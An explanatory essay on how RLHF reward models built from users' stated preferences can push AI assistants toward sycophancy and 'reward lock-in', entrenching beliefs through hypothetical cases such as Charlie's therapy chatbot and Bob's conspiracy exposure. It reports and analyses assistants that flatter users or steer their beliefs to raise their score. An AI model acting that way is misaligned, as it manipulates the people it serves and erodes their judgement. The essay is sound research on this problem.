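# How AI assistants trained on stated preferences can entrench their users' beliefs

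## How an assistant is trained on what people say they want

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude begin as language models, programs that continue a text one small piece at a time. A developer then trains the model to answer questions and follow instructions in a way people like. Much of this training has relied on people comparing two answers and saying which is better. The developer then adjusts the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. One worry is that a rating records what someone thought on a particular day, so an assistant trained heavily on such ratings might keep reinforcing a belief that the person would otherwise have come to reject.

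Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, illustrate the worry with Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot. The developer first learns Charlie's current preferences and uses them to score the chatbot's replies. It then trains the chatbot on long simulated conversations to maximize its total score. But Charlie currently approves of some unhealthy patterns in his thinking. Replies that encourage those patterns score well, so the finished chatbot will probably encourage them, even if Charlie would have come to question them later. The score accurately measures what Charlie wanted when the developer learned his preferences, but it is now out of date.

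Charlie and his chatbot are part of a thought experiment. Carroll and colleagues offer the chatbot as "one possible interpretation" of how developers train with a learned score, not as a description of any product, though most of its parts are standard.

### Collecting the ratings

The practical reason for training on comparisons is that people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one. Comparisons also work for questions that have no right answer, such as which of two explanations is clearer. *Lecture 8* of Lambert's course on RLHF shows how much the interfaces for collecting preferences vary. Raters in Anthropic's early research compared answers on an eight-point scale that allowed no tie. ChatGPT has shown users two answers side by side, and many products only have thumbs up and thumbs down buttons. When raters grade how much better one answer is, most developers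 discard the grade before training and keep only which answer the rater preferred.

InstructGPT, which OpenAI built shortly before ChatGPT, is a well-documented early case. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons. The contractors were screened and instructed, and they agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. They were not the users, so for prompts that customers had sent in, they had to guess from the text what the customer wanted.

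Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure fits the model to the "stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly the contractors and the researchers themselves. A stated preference is what someone says they want or rates as better, as opposed to what they do or would approve of after thinking it over.

### From ratings to a score

The developer next needs a way to score answers that nobody has rated. A reward model does this by predicting which answers people would prefer. It is a learned function that takes in a prompt and an answer and outputs one number. InstructGPT had a pooled reward model, a single function trained on the ratings of all the contractors. Charlie's chatbot has a per-user reward model, which reflects only his ratings.

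The commonest reward models rest on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is then

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Suppose Charlie's unhealthy pattern is to read every unanswered message as a rejection, and he tells the chatbot that a friend has gone quiet. Answer A agrees that the friend is pulling away. Answer B asks what else might explain the silence. If the reward model scores A at 1.5 and B at 0.5, the difference is 1, and the predicted chance that Charlie picks A is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 73%. A difference of 2 would raise it to about 88%. Adding ten points to both scores would leave the predicted chance the same,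 because the formula uses only the difference.

The developer fits the reward model by inferring scores from the recorded choices. For each pair, training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the winner and $y_l$ the loser. With the scores above, the loss is 0.31 if Charlie picked A and 1.31 if he picked B, so a surprising choice moves the parameters more than an expected one.

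Lambert (2025) warns in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the formula is only a useful approximation. It gives each answer a single number, although a rater may care about accuracy, tone and length, and may weigh them differently depending on how the comparison looks on the screen. Lambert also points out in the lecture that preferences drift, both while people are labelling and afterwards, and Charlie's problem comes entirely from the later drift.

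### Training the model to raise the score

Now the language model itself changes. It writes answers to a stream of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes the high-scoring kind more likely. Without a brake this can push the score up past the point where the answers are still getting better, which is over-optimisation. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of the method to text, therefore included a penalty for moving far from the starting model, and InstructGPT's developers kept it. In symbols, training looks for the model $\pi$ that achieves

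$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

Training maximizes the model's average score minus a penalty for differing from the starting model, $\pi_0$. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the two models differ in the probabilities they give to possible answers, and is zero when they are identical. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

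This problem has an exact solution in theory. The best model's probability for each answer is the starting model's probability multiplied by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses this solution as an idealised picture of training, though its $\beta$ is the reciprocal of the one here, so a larger value means more pressure towards the score.

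A small $\beta$ can make the trained model almost never give an answer that the user would sometimes choose. Suppose the starting model gives Charlie only answers A and B, equally often. With the score difference of 1 and $\beta = 1$, the trained model gives A 73% of the time, the same rate at which the reward model predicts Charlie would choose it. At $\beta = 0.5$, it gives A 88% of the time. At $\beta = 0.1$, it gives B only about once in 22,000 replies, though Charlie would still pick B roughly one time in four.

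The objective doesn't include time. Its penalty keeps the model close to its own starting point and doesn't depend on Charlie's. If he changes his mind, $r$ stays the same until developers collect new ratings and refit it. Ouyang and colleagues describe their steps as a cycle that can be repeated.

InstructGPT was also trained over a shorter horizon than Charlie's chatbot. Its reward model scored a single answer, and the episode ended there. Charlie's chatbot is trained over whole conversations, so a reply can increase the reward by steering later turns. Carroll and colleagues find the incentive they call reward lock-in in this setting.

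### Why a rating can carry a belief

When people rate answers to questions of fact or interpretation, they are judging what is true as well as expressing a taste, and they make that judgement with the beliefs they already hold. Charlie is sure that his friend is pulling away, so answer A strikes him as perceptive and answer B as evasive. He chooses A because he thinks it is more accurate, not because he wants flattery. The data show only that he chose A, and they would look the same if he had liked it for being shorter. Carroll and colleagues include the role of beliefs in their definitions by tying a person's evaluations to a cognitive state, meaning everything in the person that affects how they evaluate an outcome, including beliefs and emotions as well as preferences.

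There is some evidence that this happens in real data. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, took 15,000 pairs of answers from human comparisons Anthropic had collected to train helpful assistants. They had GPT-4 describe each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful and which better matched the user's views, then fitted a statistical model to predict the human choice from those features alone. It predicted 71.3% of unseen pairs correctly, about as good as a large preference model (another name for a reward model) trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently one of the most predictive features, though not always the top one.

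No single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, enough to turn an even contest into roughly 56 to 44. Truthful answers also tended to win, all else equal. Agreement therefore seems to be one of several consistent influences on which answer wins, and a fairly weak one in any single comparison. The regression used labels produced by a language model, so it can't show what raters were thinking.

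Even a slight preference among raters affects the reward model's scores. Shapira and colleagues argue that if raters favour answers that affirm a stance, the learned reward will favour agreement, because the reward model is trained only to reproduce what raters chose. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model affirms a user's view at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. Charlie's answer A would be sycophantic if the friend is in fact just busy.

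### Stated, revealed and reflective preferences

"What people want" can mean different things, as another example from Carroll and colleagues shows. Alice, who has health problems, asks her assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget all that and help her order fast food.

Both of those requests are stated preferences, and they conflict. Suppose the assistant can also see that Alice has bought a burger most Fridays for a year, including the Fridays when she praised the salad. Her revealed preference, which an observer would infer from her behaviour, is for a burger on Fridays. Her reflective endorsement is what she would approve of after informed and unpressured thought, say on a full stomach with her test results in front of her. She might endorse the original rule or a looser one that allows a burger on Fridays, and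 nobody can tell which from her order history.

Economists have long distrusted attempts to treat choices and different kinds of preferences as the same thing. Lambert cites Amartya Sen, who argued in 1973 that choice is not the same as preference, and Albert Hirschman, who argued in 1984 that people have preferences about their own preferences. Alice's wish not to want fast food is an example of what Hirschman described. Her case is also a reason not to always follow the latest request, since many people would favor the rule she set earlier.

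Ratings capture stated preferences, while counts of messages and return visits capture revealed ones. Reflective endorsement is much harder to collect, and developers mostly just state it as an aim. For example, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), the statement of principles that Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, accepts reliance on the assistant of a kind the user "would endorse on reflection". It also separates a user's immediate desires from their deeper goals and long-term wellbeing. Charlie's reward model does not make this separation and contains his ratings along with whatever he believed when he gave them.

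### What else shapes an assistant in 2026

Human ratings are only part of a current assistant's training. Lambert calls RLHF "just one piece of post-training", alongside imitation of example answers and practice on tasks with checkable results. On checkable tasks, a program compares a mathematical answer with the known solution or runs tests on code, without using a rater's opinion. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes another method for open-ended work, in which the developer breaks quality down into a rubric of explicit criteria and a second language model grades each answer against them.

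According to *JudgmentBench* (2026), rubrics and pairwise preferences are now the two dominant sources of training signal for tasks with no checkable answer. Some researchers use preference data to learn how to generate rubrics, so raters' opinions can also influence training that uses rubrics.

Written principles discourage Charlie's outcome more directly. Askell and colleagues tell the model to avoid sycophancy and not to encourage heavy engagement or reliance that goes against the person's interest. Developers can also have a model generate training examples from such principles, without human ratings.

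Developers still use ratings, though. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which it released in July, lists "preference selection" among the tasks of its paid crowd workers. In *Who's in Charge?*, a study of how Claude conversations can distort users' judgement, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) write that human feedback still plays a central role in training, and that most preference datasets capture short-term preferences. Neither source gives proportions, and companies publish little about this part of their work, so outsiders can't tell how much of any one assistant's behaviour comes from ratings and how much from principles or rubrics. The mix probably also differs by topic. Charlie's question about his friend has no answer key, so a checking program can't score the replies, and the developer has to rely on somebody's judgement of what a good reply looks like.

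## What it means to entrench a belief

Six months from now Charlie might still think that his friend is pulling away, and the chatbot might have nothing to do with it. He could be right, or just stubborn. To say that the chatbot entrenched his belief is to make a narrower claim, with three conditions:

1. Charlie holds the belief more firmly, or for longer, than he would have under natural evolution, meaning the way his cognitive state would have changed had the chatbot done nothing.
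2. The chatbot's behaviour caused the difference.
3. That behaviour would have strengthened the belief whether or not it was true.

A chatbot entrenches Charlie's belief if he ends up more confident than he would have been without it, not necessarily more confident than when he started. Suppose he starts out 80% sure. Without the chatbot, he would have dropped to 40% within a month, because the friend eventually wrote back. With the chatbot agreeing every evening, he drops only to 70%. The chatbot has entrenched his belief even though his confidence has fallen.

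The condition about causes matters because no one can see both histories. People instead compare Charlie with other users, or with a guess about what he would otherwise believe, and something other than the chatbot may explain the difference. If both histories were visible, the condition would add nothing, because they differ only in what the chatbot did.

We can often apply the condition about truth without knowing whether the friend is really pulling away, by looking at how the assistant treats someone who believes the opposite. Batista and Griffiths (2026) give an example in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. A chatbot will probably agree with a user who asks whether films are getting longer, and also with one who asks whether they are getting shorter. Films can't be doing both, so the agreement doesn't depend on how long films are.

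A chatbot's support for a belief can also depend only partly on whether the belief is true. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models a chatbot that never lies but chooses which facts to mention. In each round it receives two facts, each with a 60% chance of favouring the true answer to a yes-or-no question, and tells the user one of them. If it picks at random, a user who holds the false answer hears support for it 40% of the time, and a user who holds the true answer hears support 60% of the time. If it always picks the more agreeable fact, those figures rise to 64% and 84%. The 20-point gap between the two users comes from the facts. The 24-point increase comes from the chatbot's selection and is the same for both users, so only that part can entrench a belief.

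### Neighbouring ideas

Sycophancy is the concept closest to entrenchment, but it is a property of what the assistant writes. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) proposes that a reply is sycophantic if the user has revealed a belief, preference or self-image and the reply moves towards it at the expense of some independent judgement or needed correction. The reply need not contain a factual error, and the test does not depend on the user's reaction, so researchers can measure sycophancy without any users. According to *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026), they typically vary the user's apparent stance and check whether the model's judgement shifts with it. Charlie could read a sycophantic reply and go on believing exactly what he believed before. A tactless rebuttal, however, might entrench his belief without any flattery.

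The tendency behind sycophancy may not always lead a model to agree with the user either. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that models often shift towards a claim in their prompt even when nobody presents it as the user's view. When a seemingly reliable source contradicts the user, models agree with the source more often than with the user. So a model that usually agrees with Charlie might start to contradict him if he pasted in a reliable-looking article that disagreed with him.

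Entrenching a belief means keeping someone from giving it up, or slowing the process, whereas persuasion moves them to a view they didn't hold. Surveys taken before and after would pick up persuasion but could easily miss entrenchment, because the person's view can appear unchanged.

Confirmation bias comes from the user. In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2-4-6 fitted a hidden rule and asked them to find it by proposing other triples. People who guessed "increasing even numbers" mostly tried triples such as 8-10-12, which fitted their guess, and so didn't discover that the rule was just "increasing numbers". An assistant can also pick examples that match the user's guess. Batista and Griffiths argue that even a user without confirmation bias can then grow surer without getting closer to the truth. Both probably happen in real conversations, and when Charlie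 asks a leading question and gets an agreeable answer, the chatbot is responsible only for the answer.

An echo chamber comes from selection among sources. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) describes one as forming when a recommender system keeps showing people a single agreeable view. A feed mostly ranks posts that other people have written. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) points out that an assistant writes new text, so it can respond to the objection a user raised a minute ago.

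Qiu and colleagues use "lock-in" to mean that one set of ideas becomes dominant across a whole population and the alternatives fade. Beliefs can become entrenched without lock-in, since a million users could each grow surer of a different opinion. Lock-in can also happen without preserving everyone's starting belief. In one of Qiu and colleagues' simulations, 100 AI agents playing members of the public began in two camps over the legacy of the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg. They kept consulting an "authority" that was only summarizing their own views, and after 200 rounds they had nearly all converged, which means at least one camp had given up its first opinion.

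Carroll and colleagues describe reward lock-in as a system keeping one person judging things the same way when they would otherwise have changed. The system may preserve a taste or a mood rather than a belief.

### Beliefs and preferences

"Entrenchment" here applies only to beliefs, because the condition about truth can't apply to tastes. An assistant could lock in Charlie's liking for long, gentle replies, and he might come to regret that liking, but it can't be false the way his belief about his friend can be.

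In their formal model, Carroll and colleagues use a single variable, $\theta$, for a person's whole cognitive state, including both beliefs and preferences, because methods for learning rewards mix its parts together. For example, people who click on clickbait appear to like it, and a weak chess player's moves can look like a wish to lose. Carroll and colleagues agree that it seems strange to say someone's reward function has changed when they have only learned something new about the world, but they doubt that anyone can fully separate beliefs from preferences in practice.

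The story of Alice, who asked her assistant to refuse her requests for unhealthy food, continues with an assistant trained to maximize her future satisfaction. It learns that soothing her health worries works better than urging her to eat well, and she ends up happily eating fast food. She may have decided that she cares more about pleasure than about health, or she may now think burgers are safer for her than they are, which a doctor could correct. The model combines preferences and beliefs in $\theta$, so it doesn't distinguish between these two changes.

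Carroll and colleagues also describe two cases with the same mathematical structure. In one, a system turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist. In the other, an AI trainer nudges a tired Diana to exercise. Bob would have hated the change beforehand and Diana dislikes the nudge, but both are glad afterwards. Many people would object only to the first case. Part of the reason is surely that Bob now believes falsehoods, which the mathematics doesn't represent separately. A designer could account for false beliefs, for instance by scoring outcomes as the person would judge them with correct beliefs, so that misleading the person wouldn't raise the score. But somebody would then have to decide which beliefs were correct.

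### Hard cases

A true belief can also be entrenched. Suppose Charlie's friend really is pulling away, but the chatbot agreed only because Charlie thought so. Charlie is now surer of something true for a bad reason. In Chandra and colleagues' simulations, a chatbot that usually validates the user makes some users nearly certain of the false answer and others nearly certain of the true one, by the same process. Those who reach the true answer have learned no more about when to trust the chatbot than those who reach the false one. If the friend later wants to make up, Charlie may be just as slow to notice as he would be if his belief had been false from the start.

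Now suppose the chatbot goes through six months of Charlie's messages with his friend and shows him that the friend's replies have been getting shorter. Charlie's belief grows firmer because of evidence, so this isn't entrenchment, provided the chatbot would also have shown him messages pointing the other way.

An assistant can change beliefs largely through evidence, at least when it argues against them. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) had a chatbot dispute conspiracy theories with people who believed them. Belief fell by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale, but by only 3.8 when they told the chatbot to persuade without facts or reasoning. However, good evidence can mislead when it is shared selectively. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018), a study of how propagandists sway policy makers, finds that sharing only the convenient results works best when the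 question is difficult and each scientist has little data. A few ambiguous messages from a friend also provide little data on a difficult question.

Alice's resolution to eat well is not a belief, so an assistant doesn't entrench one just by holding her to it. But it could entrench a belief through what it tells her. Reminding her of her test results is fine. Telling her that one burger would undo a month of progress could entrench a mistake if the claim is false, even though she asked for help keeping her resolution. Her request might make the tactic easier to forgive, depending on how far her earlier wishes should override her later ones.

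It is harder to tell whether an assistant has entrenched a religious conviction that the user never doubts. Suppose a devout woman has used an assistant for years to help her write prayers. If her faith would have been just as firm without it, the assistant has entrenched nothing, however often it affirmed her faith. But firmness can mean resistance to doubt as well as confidence. Two people may both feel certain, while only one of them would waver after a bereavement. An assistant could make the woman's faith more resistant to doubt without anyone noticing unless she was bereaved. Nobody can settle to everyone's satisfaction which religion is true, but comparing the assistant's effect on people with opposing beliefs still helps. If it strengthens a Christian and a Muslim equally in doctrines that contradict each other, its effect doesn't depend on which doctrine is true.

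In the last case, a user correctly believes that a vaccine is safe, but without the assistant a forceful relative would have talked her out of it. The assistant entrenched her belief if it preserved it by praising her good sense, even though she is better off, but not if it explained the safety trials fairly. "Natural" evolution only means evolution without the assistant, so it includes the influence of relatives, advertisers and cults. Carroll and colleagues likewise warn that it is not guaranteed to be good. A belief can therefore be entrenched whether or not the user would have been better off without the assistant.

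### The history nobody observes

The weak point is the baseline, which is what Charlie would have believed without the chatbot. Nobody observed that, because he used it. Carroll and colleagues assume that the system has a policy of doing nothing, but concede that it is hard to say what this would be in practice. They point to a similar dispute about whether social media algorithms "amplify" some posts, in which researchers have compared an algorithm with a chronological feed, with random recommendations, with other algorithms and with no platform at all. For Charlie's chatbot, doing nothing could mean showing a blank screen or politely refusing to discuss the friend. Faced with a blank screen, he might have phoned his sister, whose own views about the friend could have influenced his.

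Whether a chatbot appears to entrench a belief can depend on what it is compared with. Batista and Griffiths gave 557 people a version of Wason's task in which a chatbot supplied the examples and the rule was "all even numbers". With an ordinary GPT-5.1 chatbot, 5.9% of those who gave a final answer found the rule. With a chatbot told to fit its examples to the user's guess, 8.4% did, which is not a significant difference. But 14.1% found the rule when the examples contradicted their guess, and 29.5% did when the examples came from a random list. Everyone used a chatbot, so the experiment can't show how people would have done alone.

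Randomized experiments can estimate how beliefs would have changed anyway, but only on average. In a second experiment, Costello and colleagues had some believers discuss their conspiracy theory with a chatbot, while a control group discussed an unrelated subject, such as cats and dogs. Belief fell by 14.6 points in the first group and 1.4 in the control group. The control group's drop estimates what would have happened anyway, including the tendency of people with extreme answers to give milder ones when asked again. Among people who started above the midpoint of the scale, 23.1% of the first group ended below it, compared with 1.5% of the controls. We can't tell which individuals in the first group would have crossed the midpoint anyway. Participants also gave their second rating right after the conversation, whereas the worry about Charlie is about change over months.

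Over months of use, cause and effect become hard to separate. Li and colleagues note that if someone becomes more isolated while using an assistant, the assistant may be contributing to the isolation, or the person may be turning to it because they are isolated. A user's next question may also reflect the assistant's previous answer, so a chat log is a poor guide to what the user would have thought without the assistant.

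He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, avoid the unobserved history by defining belief entrenchment differently. Someone who weighs evidence properly can't predict which way the next piece will push them, so their starting belief shouldn't predict how it will change. He and colleagues therefore fit a line through many cases,

$$\Delta b = \beta_0 + \beta_1\, b_{\text{prior}} + \epsilon,$$

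where $b_{\text{prior}}$ is the starting probability, $\Delta b$ is the change in it and $\epsilon$ is the error. A positive slope $\beta_1$ means that higher starting beliefs tend to go with larger upward changes. If it is 0.1, someone who starts at 80% will on average move 5 points further upwards than someone who starts at 30%.

He and colleagues used this measure to study the reasoning of language models, not their users. It needs many cases because the evidence in any single case may have favoured the original belief. Applied to users, it would show a pattern but not whether the assistant caused it. It would also miss the simplest kind of entrenchment, because the slope would be zero if every user's confidence stayed exactly the same while contrary evidence accumulated.

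## The argument that optimising initial preferences locks them in

Charlie's chatbot fails him because the way it is scored stays the same, even though he could have changed. Carroll and colleagues make this precise with a model in which the person can change along with the world. The model extends the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a task with many steps.

### A decision process in which people change

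A Markov decision process has states, actions, a transition rule and a reward function. In chess, the state is the position on the board and the actions are the legal moves. The transition rule gives the probability of each possible next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. The reward function gives each step a number, perhaps 1 for a winning move and 0 for any other. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward.

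A win at chess is worth the same throughout the game, so one reward function is enough. An assistant's user, though, may come to judge the same reply differently. The dynamic-reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP, therefore has these parts:

- $S$, the states of the outside world, such as the conversation so far.
- $\Theta$, the cognitive states the person could be in.
- $A$, the actions open to the system.
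- $T(s', \theta' \mid s, \theta, a)$, the probability that action $a$ leads to world state $s'$ and cognitive state $\theta'$, starting from $s$ and $\theta$.
- $R_\theta(s, a, s')$, the score that the person would give to a step if they were in cognitive state $\theta$. There is one such function for every $\theta$.

Each reward function can score any step, including one that occurs when the person is in a different cognitive state. Someone who despises conspiracy theories can say today how they would feel about an assistant giving them such theories next year, even if they would enjoy them by then.

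A designer could instead treat the person's mind as part of the ordinary state and keep a single reward function. But the designer would still have to decide whether to score next year's step by the person's judgement today or by their judgement next year. Carroll and colleagues prove that once the designer has chosen a rule for scoring whole histories, an ordinary Markov decision process can reproduce it. The DR-MDP adds a way to write down and compare the competing rules.

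Carroll and colleagues define $R_\theta$ as the reward function that the best available method of reward learning would produce if a developer applied it to the person in state $\theta$. They doubt that anyone could recover a person's one "true" reward function, or that one exists.

### Two ways of adding up the score

Suppose an interaction lasts $H$ steps, numbered from 0 to $H-1$. Write $x_t$ for step $t$ as a whole, meaning the state at that point, the system's action and the state that follows. The real-time-reward objective scores each step by the cognitive state the person is in at that step:

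$$U_{\mathrm{RT}} = R_{\theta_0}(x_0) + R_{\theta_1}(x_1) + \dots + R_{\theta_{H-1}}(x_{H-1}).$$

The initial-reward objective scores every step by the cognitive state the person started in:

$$U_{\mathrm{IR}} = R_{\theta_0}(x_0) + R_{\theta_0}(x_1) + \dots + R_{\theta_0}(x_{H-1}).$$

The formulas differ only in the subscript on $\theta$. They are two of the paper's eight candidate objectives, and Charlie's chatbot maximizes the second.

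The model also allows an exact definition of influence. Let $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ be the policy of doing nothing, and let $\xi^\theta = (\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1})$ be the sequence of cognitive states the person passes through. The person's natural evolution is the probability distribution over such sequences under $\pi_{\text{noop}}$. A policy $\pi$ influences the person if it gives a different distribution:

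$$\mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta \mid \pi) \neq \mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}}).$$

An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that maximizes it changes how the person would otherwise have developed. This definition includes influence that is only a side effect. For example, if a developer rewarded a system only for acting as randomly as possible, and random behaviour happened to change people, the objective would count as creating an incentive for influence even though changing people did not raise the score.

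### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, a system can either leave Bob alone or show him conspiracy theories. One exposure is enough to turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues give the example the same payoffs as their story of Diana and her AI trainer:

| How Bob scores the step | System leaves him alone | System shows him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
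| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | 100 |

Suppose Bob starts out natural and the developer uses the real-time-reward objective. The first exposure lowers the total reward by 100 because natural Bob scores it, but each later exposure raises it by 100 because influenced Bob scores it.

| Number of steps | Total if the system leaves him alone | Total if it shows him conspiracy theories |
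|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

So influencing Bob is worthwhile from the third step on. Any value from 0 to 33 for leaving him alone would give the same answer.

The initial-reward objective protects this Bob from conspiracy theories. It scores every exposure at −100, however much he might later enjoy it, so the best policy never shows him one.

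But suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developer learns his preferences. Every exposure to a conspiracy theory then scores 100 and every step without one scores −100, so the best policy is to keep showing him conspiracy theories. If Bob recovers, the next exposure still scores 100, so the system shows it to him and turns him back into a conspiracy theorist, even though the recovered Bob would score that step at −100. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in.

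Scoring by Bob's current preferences would not reliably protect him either. If he recovered with three or more steps to go, the real-time-reward objective would also favour turning him back, because one bad step would be followed by at least two good ones. With one or two steps left, it would favour leaving him alone, whereas the initial-reward objective favours another exposure right up to the last step.

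Under the formal definition, the system has influenced Bob if he had some chance of recovering permanently without it, but not if he would have remained a conspiracy theorist anyway.

Carroll and colleagues invented these payoffs, choosing numbers that Bob might plausibly give if someone asked him. They offer their examples as proofs that each objective can fail, and one consistent counterexample is enough to refute the claim that scoring by initial preferences never produces unwanted influence. But we can't infer from the example how many real users resemble Bob, or how often a real system would find the policy that locks them in. Real developers also have to estimate a user's reward functions and how the user changes. The model gives the designer perfect knowledge of both, so ignorance can't be the cause of the failure in the example.

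A critic might object that if natural Bob dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, he should dread ten years of it more than one, so his −100 should grow with the length of the interaction. Carroll and colleagues reply that influenced Bob could inflate his own numbers in the same way, and each could keep raising them to exceed the other's. The objection applies mainly to the real-time-reward objective, which adds up scores from different versions of a person as if they shared a scale. The initial-reward objective uses only one version's scores, so Bob's lock-in doesn't depend on the comparison.

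That shared scale causes another problem. In another of the paper's examples, a person in their original state scores being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. Once influenced, they score being left alone at 25 and being influenced at 20. In both states they prefer to be left alone. Over three steps, leaving them alone earns 15 in real-time reward, while influencing them twice and then stopping earns $0 + 20 + 25 = 45$. The objective therefore favours influence that the person opposes both before and after, only because the influenced person scores both options higher.

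### The argument in steps

Bob's case suggests a general argument:

1. People's judgements change over time, and an assistant can affect how they change.
2. A developer learns a user's judgements at the start and goes on scoring the assistant by them.
3. The developer trains the assistant to maximize the total score over a long interaction.
4. The behaviour that scores best alters how the user would otherwise have changed.
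5. It does so by keeping the user in the starting cognitive state, or by returning them to it.

If all of these hold, the assistant locks in the user's initial preferences. If the cognitive state includes a belief that the assistant would have supported whether or not it was true, the assistant also entrenches that belief. Each step in this argument can be challenged.

### Whether people's judgements really change

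*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) brings together plenty of evidence from psychology and economics that preferences change. People plan to wait for the larger of two rewards while both are far off, then switch to the smaller, earlier one as it gets close. Hunger and arousal alter how patient people are and how they evaluate risks. Choosing an option can make someone value it more, most often when their original preference was weak or uncertain. Wording can also affect preferences. People favour a medical treatment more when a doctor describes it by its survival rate than by its mortality rate, even though the two figures are equivalent.

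The objection is that these may not be changes in what people fundamentally want. The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that appealing to changing tastes is usually a way of hiding a failed analysis. They treat a person's underlying tastes as fixed and explain differences in behaviour by differences in circumstances. Someone who switches to the smaller reward may simply discount the future inconsistently.

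The argument for lock-in holds even if Stigler and Becker are right about some cases. If Charlie's ratings would be different next year, this year's reward model will be out of date, whether the cause is a new taste, belief or mood.

A better objection is that developers should ignore some changes. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) studies people whose moral judgements shifted between sessions. Two groups came to rely on fewer features of the cases over time. They may have stopped thinking about all the information, in which case a developer might do better to keep their earlier judgements, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case the developer should follow the later ones. Their answers alone don't show which happened. A developer who holds the score fixed treats every change as one to ignore.

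### Refitting the score

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that even assistants that adapt to each user target the preferences inferred so far and don't allow for later change. The natural remedy is for the developer to collect new ratings periodically and refit the reward model, rather than keep using an old score.

But a user who is already locked in will probably restate the same preference. If the developer asks Bob what he wants while he is a conspiracy theorist, he will request more conspiracy theories, and the new reward model will match the old one.

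Refitting helps if it happens after Bob has recovered and before he relapses. Suppose that in the model he has a one in a hundred chance of recovering by himself on any given day, and that the next day's exposure always turns him back. He is then in his natural state on about one day in a hundred, so a developer who refits the system once a month would catch him in that state about once every eight years. If he relapsed more slowly, so that each recovery lasted two months, a monthly refit would catch every one, and from then on the system would leave him alone.

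Carroll and colleagues also analyse the extreme case, in which the system replans at every step using the person's current preferences. It leaves Bob alone as soon as he recovers, but if he hasn't recovered, it still shows him conspiracy theories. So frequent refitting can protect a change of mind that has already happened, but it can't create the opportunity for one.

Refitting can even cause the problem when many people share an assistant. Qiu and colleagues model a group estimating an unknown quantity, such as the true temperature of a room. Each user takes noisy measurements and combines them with the assistant's estimate. The assistant has no measurements of its own and learns its estimate from the users. The users treat that estimate as independent evidence, although it is partly based on their own opinions, so they count the same evidence twice. The assistant then learns from their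 inflated confidence, and the cycle repeats.

The outcome depends on how much each side trusts the other. Let $N$ be the number of agents, made up of one assistant and $N-1$ users. Let $\lambda_1$ be the weight the assistant gives to each user's stated belief, and $\lambda_2$ the weight each user gives to the assistant's. A weight of 1 means treating the other's belief as just as trustworthy as one's own. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group fails to reach the truth, with probability 1, when

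$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1 \lambda_2 > 1,$$

and reaches it with probability 1 otherwise. With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 on each side are enough. In their simulations, all 15 runs ended on a false value when the left-hand side was 1.1, while the runs converged on the truth when it was 0.9.

For one user with a personal assistant, $N-1$ is 1, so the product of the two weights has to exceed 1, which requires at least one side to trust the other more than itself. Refitting to a single user is therefore much less dangerous in this model than refitting to a crowd. The model leaves out things that would help the group, such as users who check facts elsewhere and assistants that have sources of knowledge other than their users. People also tend to give each opinion less weight as a crowd grows, so the condition doesn't automatically hold for an assistant with millions of users.

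### Shortening the horizon

The horizon is the number of steps over which training adds up the score. A developer could shorten it so that steering a user towards some later state doesn't raise the assistant's score. InstructGPT's horizon was already this short, because its reward model scored one answer at a time. Carroll and colleagues find that changing the horizon can affect the assistant's influence on users in three ways, not all of which change it in the same direction.

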